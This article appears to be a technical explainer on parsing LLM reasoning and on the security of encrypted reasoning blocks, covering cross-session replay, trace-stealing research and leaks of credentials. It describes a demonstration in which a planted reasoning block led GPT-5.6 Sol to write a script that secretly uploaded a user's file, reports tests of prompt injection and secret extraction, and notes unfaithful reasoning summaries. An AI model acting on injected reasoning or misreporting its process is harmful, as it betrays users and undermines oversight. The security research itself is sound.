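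The choice matters more for tool calls. When the length limit cuts off a call, vLLM's engine-based parsers drop the incomplete markup in both streamed and complete replies, while its older parsers return it as raw text in complete replies. NVIDIA's *Dynamo v1.3.0* announces that the server recovers truncated calls instead of dropping them, while keeping raw markup out of the visible answer. Recovery helps if only the closing tag is missing. But if the limit cuts off a file path, the repaired call could name the wrong folder, and deleting that folder would do more harm than returning an error.

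### Running several parsers on the same outputs

In differential testing, a developer gives the same input to several programs and looks for differences in their output. To test reasoning parsers this way, the developer compares the hidden region, the visible answer and the tool calls that each parser returns.

Such a test could reveal a flaw in NVIDIA's parser for DeepSeek-R1. According to its documentation, the parser discards any text before the first opening tag, then looks for a closing tag. R1's template puts the opening tag in the prompt, so a normal output consists of the reasoning, CLOSE and the answer. If a user asked how the format works and the answer mentioned the opening tag, the parser would, under this rule, discard the reasoning, the real CLOSE and the answer up to that mention. It would then find no closing tag and class the rest as reasoning, so the user would get a blank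 reply. A parser that split at the first CLOSE would show the whole answer.

A developer can also test a single parser by comparing its streamed result with its result for the complete text. The two should match however the server divides the output. An output of *n* tokens has *n* − 1 places where a piece can end, so there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways to divide it. A 12-token output has 2,048, few enough to test them all. This test would probably have caught the vLLM bug that ashwing could reproduce only at some chunk sizes.

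Disagreements between parsers are common enough to affect product design. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling & Reasoning Parsing* cites "subtle behavioral differences" between the parsers in vLLM, SGLang and its own TensorRT-LLM as background for parsing in one shared layer. Differential testing cannot show which of two parsers is right, so developers still need a specification. It also misses errors that all the parsers share. For example, if a model quotes CLOSE with the reserved token, every parser that splits at the first CLOSE will make the same mistake.

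### Which repair helps with which failure

| Repair | Removes | Reduces | Leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising output tags only by ID | False boundaries from tags spelled in ordinary tokens | | Missing tags, and quotations that use the reserved token |
| Prefix buffering | Tags missed because a piece ended inside them | | Tags the model puts in the wrong place |
| One set of rules for reasoning, tools and both delivery modes | Contradictory rules for the same output | Text lost between parsers, if two copies still run | Reasoning written in the answer |
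| Constrained decoding of the whole output | Missing, repeated or misordered tags in finished outputs | Reasoning in the answer, if the answer format is narrow | Loops, and reasoning in free-text answers |
| Closing tag written by the server | Reasoning that never closes before the limit | | Reasoning that continues after the tag |
| Escaping tags in untrusted text | Reserved IDs from typed tags on the list | Role confusion in models that rely on those IDs | Imitated style, and injection without tags |
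| Random delimiters in the prompt | | Accidental matches and forged boundaries | Injection without delimiters |
| Withholding malformed output | Display of complete replies that fail the format check | Exposure while streaming | Well-formed outputs with the boundary in the wrong place |
| Differential testing | | Parser bugs that reach users | Errors all parsers share, and errors by the model |

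## Separate fields, encryption and the secrecy of reasoning

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google avoid some parsing problems by returning the reasoning and the answer as separate items, each labeled by type, instead of as tagged text. Their programming interfaces also keep the raw reasoning unreadable. A client that displays only the answer items doesn't need to parse the text for reasoning tags.

### Typed fields and the step that fills them

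Anthropic's *Thinking* describes a reply from Claude as a list of blocks. If a user asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the list contains a block of type "thinking" with notes on the calculation and a block of type "text" with the answer. Tool calls have their own type. When streaming, the server names each block's type before it sends the content, so the client doesn't have to work out where a piece belongs. OpenAI's interface similarly returns a reasoning item followed by a message.

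The label that marks a block as reasoning or answer is in a separate field from the block's text, much as a parameterised query keeps user input separate from the command. If Claude quotes a think tag while explaining chat templates, the tag arrives inside a text block, and the client can display it as ordinary text.

However, typed fields separate reasoning from the answer only if the step that fills them sorts the text correctly. vLLM also returns separate fields, but it fills them by parsing a tagged stream, which is how GLM-4.7's reasoning ended up in the answer field.

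Outsiders cannot see how commercial providers' servers fill the separate fields, but the providers' models may well write a single marked-up stream too. Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 5, with thinking switched off, can occasionally write tool calls as plain text or include internal XML tags in its visible output. The GPT-5 replies that a developer reported as beginning with reasoning steps also came through a typed interface.

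A block's type does not always show who should read it. Between tool calls, some Claude models write short progress updates for the person watching. Each update arrives as a thinking block, and when summaries are on, the client cannot distinguish it from reasoning. Anthropic has added a beta display setting that leaves the reasoning blocks empty, so only the updates contain text.

Clients can also mishandle block types. When Anthropic's server redacts part of the reasoning for safety, it returns that part as a separate type of block, which the client must send back with the others. Code that sends back only the ordinary thinking blocks silently drops the redacted ones and breaks the exchange.

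### Where the reasoning is kept between turns

A model may need its earlier reasoning after a tool call, so either the provider or the client has to keep it.

OpenAI can store the reasoning on its own servers. The client then sends the ID of the previous response, and the server looks up the reasoning. This doesn't suit customers with a zero data retention agreement. For them, and for anyone who switches storage off, the server encrypts the reasoning and returns it to the client. The client stores it without being able to read it and sends it back on the next turn.

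Anthropic returns an encrypted copy of the full reasoning in the "signature" field of each thinking block. Any readable text in the block is a summary by a different model, and the server omits this summary by default for many Claude models. On the next turn, the server rebuilds the reasoning from the encrypted copy and ignores anything the client has written into an empty summary, so a client cannot insert its own words that way.

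Google's *Thought signatures*, a guide to the interface as of June 2026, compares the encrypted text to a "save state" from which Gemini resumes after a tool returns its result. If a required signature is missing, Gemini 3 models reject the request with error 400. The client must also return each signature in its original part of the message, because merging parts loses the thought's position.

### Encryption, authentication and binding

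A provider that hands its reasoning to clients can protect it in three ways:

- Encryption prevents anyone without the key from reading a block.
- Authentication lets the server detect any change to a block.
- Binding restricts a block to a particular context, such as one account, conversation or model.

Outside researchers infer that the providers use authenticated encryption with associated data, a standard method that supplies encryption and authentication. It can also supply binding, but only if the provider chooses the associated data with that in mind. In simplified form, the server takes a secret key *K*, the reasoning *m* and some associated data *a*, and computes a ciphertext *c* and a check value *v*:

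(*c*, *v*) = Seal(*K*, *m*, *a*)

When the block comes back, the server computes

Open(*K*, *c*, *v*, *a*′)

This returns the reasoning *m* if *c* and *v* are unchanged and *a*′ equals *a*. Otherwise it returns an error.

Suppose Ben copies an encrypted block of reasoning from a log that Ana has published of her session, and sends it in his own conversation. If *a* is only the version number of the format, the server does the same calculation whoever sends the block, so Ben's unaltered copy passes. The server then decrypts it and gives Ana's reasoning to the model in Ben's conversation. The encryption and the check for alterations both worked, but neither tests whether the block belongs in his conversation.

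Now suppose *a* contains Ana's account, the model's name and a hash of the conversation so far. The server computes *a*′ from Ben's request, gets a different account and a different hash, and rejects the block. The server must take the account from the request because a label inside the block would always give Ana's account, and the server would accept the block from Ben again.

### Blocks that worked in other people's sessions

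In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, the cryptographer Green (2026) reported in May that OpenAI's and Anthropic's blocks lacked this kind of binding. Altering a block always produced an error, but sending an unaltered one from another session, or even another account, did not. In one test, a number from one account's reasoning appeared in a reply to another account. However, most replayed blocks had no visible effect, and the models mostly followed instructions not to reveal what they had reasoned about.

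Green inferred that each provider probably used one global key for all its customers. The associated data can still bind each block, so the single key is not itself the flaw. Separate keys for each account would stop Ben, but Ana could still reuse a block in another conversation. A single key does create a different risk, because the secrecy of every customer's reasoning depends on it, even for customers who chose zero data retention.

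OpenAI told Green that it could not reproduce his report. Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might add a warning to its documentation. Green accepted that as reasonable but still advised both companies to stop blocks from working across sessions and accounts, although he couldn't say exactly what harm such reuse might cause.

By August, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) had shown in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that outsiders could recover the reasoning from blocks made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. The researchers had no original text to compare with the recovered reasoning, but on 120 programming problems its length was usually close to the length the provider had counted.

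Many blocks also worked across models. In July 2026, every Gemini model tested accepted blocks from every other. Claude models accepted one another's blocks, except those from Claude Fable 5, which only Fable 5 accepted. The GPT-5.6 models accepted reasoning from earlier generations. Even a carefully protected model's reasoning could therefore be exposed through a less protected model that accepted its blocks.

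To measure the risk to users, the team collected 6,708 agent sessions that people had published on GitHub and Hugging Face. The 315,320 reasoning blocks in them yielded 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials, such as passwords and access keys. These counts are approximate because a language model did the sorting. About 0.3 per cent of the blocks contained a leak, but 4.9 per cent of the sessions had at least one, since an average session contained 47 blocks.

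Some of the personal data belonged to people invented for benchmarks, but genuine user sessions also contained sensitive data, including 62 API keys, 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses. Of the 704 sensitive items that the team recovered from these sessions, 64 were entirely absent from the visible conversation. The other 640 also appeared in the readable log, at least in part, so most of this data would have been exposed even if nobody could open the blocks.

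The 64 hidden items are more troubling because the people who published them could not have found them by reading the log. Some may have come from the model's memory, and others may have stayed in the blocks after the user deleted them from the visible text. Leaks often followed a request to anonymise a session. The model reread the conversation and, in its hidden reasoning, listed the values it had to remove. A user who tried to clean up a log could therefore add another copy of the secrets, which others could read but the user could not.

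The missing binding also let an attacker plant reasoning in a shared session that someone else might continue. In one demonstration, a user asked GPT-5.6 Sol for a script to add a slide to a presentation. Because of a planted block, the script also uploaded the presentation to an outside server, though nothing in the visible conversation mentioned this. Models often follow reasoning inserted by someone else, and authentication did not prevent the attack because the planted block was genuine model output.

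Panfilov and colleagues informed the model providers, Microsoft, and Hugging Face before publishing, and deleted the secrets after counting them. All the model providers acknowledged the report, and the same methods then stopped working.

### The proposed fixes and what has changed

The most thorough fix that Panfilov and colleagues propose is to keep all reasoning on the server and give the client only a random ID. They write that this rules out replay, but it does so only if the server also checks who is sending the ID. Without that check, anyone who found an ID in a public log could use it. Storing the reasoning on the server also lets the provider delete it, which makes the ID useless. However, this fix requires more storage and a more complicated service.

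The team recommends that providers that keep using encrypted blocks bind each one to its user and conversation and reject blocks from other models. A provider could also revoke individual blocks, watch for accounts that send the same block in many sessions, and train its models to refuse requests to copy out hidden reasoning.

Anthropic and OpenAI now bind reasoning in several ways. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* sets out the technical rules, and its support article of the same name gives the reasons and dates. The table compares Anthropic's rules with those in OpenAI's current guide.

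| What has to match | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier conversation | System prompt, tools and all earlier messages, for every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and for accounts created since August 31, 2026 on several other models | Nothing inserted or edited before the reasoning, on GPT-6.2 and later; deleting whole items is allowed |
| Model | Each model reads blocks only from certain others | Same model family, and no move to a less capable model |
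| Account | Same or linked account, on Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Same organisation |
| End user | Not listed | Same user identifier, on GPT-6.2 and later |

If the model or account does not match, both companies' servers drop the reasoning and answer without it. If the earlier conversation has been changed, OpenAI's server does the same, while Anthropic's returns an error unless the developer has chosen to have the reasoning blocks dropped.

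At least some of OpenAI's rules are new. The June 2026 version of OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models* lists no rules for removing reasoning. In July, GPT-5.6 models still accepted reasoning from earlier generations, which the current rules forbid. The rule about organisations has no date and may be older than the study. Neither company credits the researchers. Both say they want to prevent distillation (training one model on another's output), and Anthropic also mentions private data in shared transcripts.

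Google's guide was written before the disclosure and describes no such binding. Google evidently changed something afterwards, because the researchers' methods stopped working on Gemini too, but the guide is too old to describe the change.

The new protection is uneven. Claude Opus 5.5 is not among the models whose blocks work only in one account, and older Claude models still read one another's reasoning. OpenAI's check on end users works only if the developer supplies an identifier for each user. If an application leaves the identifier out of every request, all its users pass the check.

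Binding also breaks some legitimate software. Programs that run long agent sessions often replace early messages with a summary, insert reminders or change the available tools. Under Anthropic's rules, any of these edits can invalidate the reasoning blocks that follow. Anthropic now offers functions for summarising a conversation and changing tools partway through. It recommends dropping the reasoning blocks only as a stopgap, because the model may then produce many more tokens.

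### The case for hiding reasoning

Binding protects Ana's reasoning from Ben better than it protects the provider's reasoning from Ana. Her own requests pass every check, and the model has to read the decrypted reasoning to use it. Panfilov and colleagues therefore call encrypted reasoning at most "semi-hidden" unless the model can resist every attempt to make it repeat what it has read. There are three main arguments that imperfect hiding may still be worthwhile.

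One reason to hide reasoning is to protect against copying. Reasoning shows how a model reached its answer, so it is better training material for a rival than the answer alone. Anthropic adds that a copied model can gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. Panfilov and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small Qwen model scored 68.4 per cent on a maths test after training on another model's answers, and 76.0 per cent after training on reconstructed reasoning as well. The result supports the claim that reasoning is valuable to a copier. But the experimenters had reconstructed that reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini's visible answers and summaries, so the result also shows that hiding the original protects only part of that value.

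Another argument for keeping reasoning secret is that it can contain harmful material that the answer leaves out, because developers often avoid training the reasoning to be harmless. In a test by Panfilov and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 gave carmakers harmless advice on preventing theft, but its reasoning described the weaknesses that thieves exploit.

The third argument concerns resistance to attack. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested how longer reasoning affects it in 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, varying the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens. In three separate tests, the models had to ignore an instruction planted in data, avoid revealing a secret key contained in their prompt, and refuse harmful requests.

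They scored the visible answers and the reasoning separately. The table gives their examples, with the percentage of attacks resisted at the lowest and highest limits. The two columns show the direction of each change, but they mostly describe different models, so they cannot be compared directly.

| Test | Visible answer only | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | QwQ-32B: about 35 → 75 | R1-Qwen-14B: about 90 → below 20 |
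| Secret key | QwQ-32B: about 60 → 80 | R1-Qwen-14B: fell by roughly 60 per cent |
| Harmful requests | Qwen3-8B: about 70 throughout | Models fell by 20 to 40 per cent |

When the models reasoned longer, their answers resisted attacks about as well or better, but their reasoning became more likely to contain the secret or the harmful text. Published claims that longer reasoning makes a model safer therefore depend on the assumption that attackers see only the answer.

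Wu and colleagues explain the decline with a simple calculation. If each token has at least a probability *p* of revealing something it should not, the chance of at least one leak in *L* tokens is

P(leak) ≥ 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴸ

With *p* at one in 10,000, the chance is about 1 per cent for 100 tokens and 80 per cent for 16,000. Real risks are less uniform, since a model working on an unrelated problem may be very unlikely to write the key. Even so, a longer text still contains everything in its opening part, so the direction of the effect hardly needs an experiment. The experiment is useful because it measured the size of the decline.

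The scoring also makes some of the decline look worse than it is. Wu and colleagues checked the reasoning for forbidden content regardless of the final answer, so a model could fail by repeating a planted instruction before rejecting it. They acknowledge that such repetition matters little for planted instructions, because the attacker usually wants to change the answer. It matters much more for a secret key, which is compromised as soon as an attacker can read it.

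The results for visible answers also have a weakness. To enforce a low limit on reasoning, the researchers inserted the closing tag and a phrase announcing the final answer. Models often keep reasoning after an inserted tag, so some of the text counted as an answer at low limits may have been reasoning. This would make short reasoning look less safe than it is.

### The case against relying on secrecy

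Hidden reasoning can leak in ways that encryption does not prevent. A parser can put it in the answer field, or the model can write it there. Wu and colleagues cite a competition in which people tried to make OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reveal their reasoning. Each model revealed it at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

Reasoning can also reveal a secret to someone who cannot read the reasoning. An observer can see how long an encrypted block is or how long the model takes to reply. Green showed in a small experiment that these measurements can disclose information the model correctly kept out of its answer. Binding does not help, because the observer is using their own session as intended. Green saw no easy remedy, since a model may need to reason about a request to decide whether to reason about it.

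Hiding reasoning also does not stop actions that a model takes while reasoning. Wu and colleagues simulated tools that a model could call in the hidden region and planted instructions meant to trigger unsafe calls. Phi-4-reasoning resisted all of them with a limit of 100 tokens but only about 87 per cent with a limit of 8,000. The models had no built-in ability to use tools this way, so the figures may not apply to commercial agents. However, an unsafe command causes harm whether or not the attacker can read the reasoning behind it.

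Few studies have yet measured private data in reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues' figure of 4.9 per cent comes from sessions that people chose to publish. They expect, plausibly, that private logs contain more, but they did not test this. Illendula and colleagues measured leaks of customer records into the hidden region, but only under deliberate attack. Wu and colleagues also cite *Leaky Thoughts*, a 2025 study by Tommaso Green and colleagues, which showed that private data can escape through reasoning by accident or through an attack. The conditions in these studies differ too much to give a general rate.

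Secrecy also disadvantages honest users, who cannot check what the reasoning contains or remove their own data from it. They have to rely on summaries, which can mislead. On a competition maths problem, the summary of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning described a step-by-step solution, but the recovered reasoning showed that the model began by recognising the problem and giving the answer, before any calculation. Panfilov and colleagues found a considerable number of unfaithful summaries but did not measure how common they are.

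One proposal is for providers to stop encrypting the reasoning of older models so that many more people could examine it. This would reveal less to competitors than publishing a new model's reasoning, but it would expose any harmful details the reasoning contains. Providers could also delete the reasoning after each turn. That would leave no reasoning block to leak later, but the model would lose earlier reasoning that it may need for a long task.

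The two sides are partly answering different questions. A provider can reasonably hide reasoning to make copying more expensive, even if some of it leaks, because copying usually takes a large amount of material. But a single leak is enough to expose a password, so an operator should keep credentials out of the model's context altogether, for example by having ordinary software add the password to a tool call after the model writes the call.

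If a secret has entered the conversation, later reasoning may repeat it, so deleting the message that contains it is not enough. Anthropic tells developers to also remove every thinking block after the secret's first appearance, even though the model then has to continue without that reasoning.
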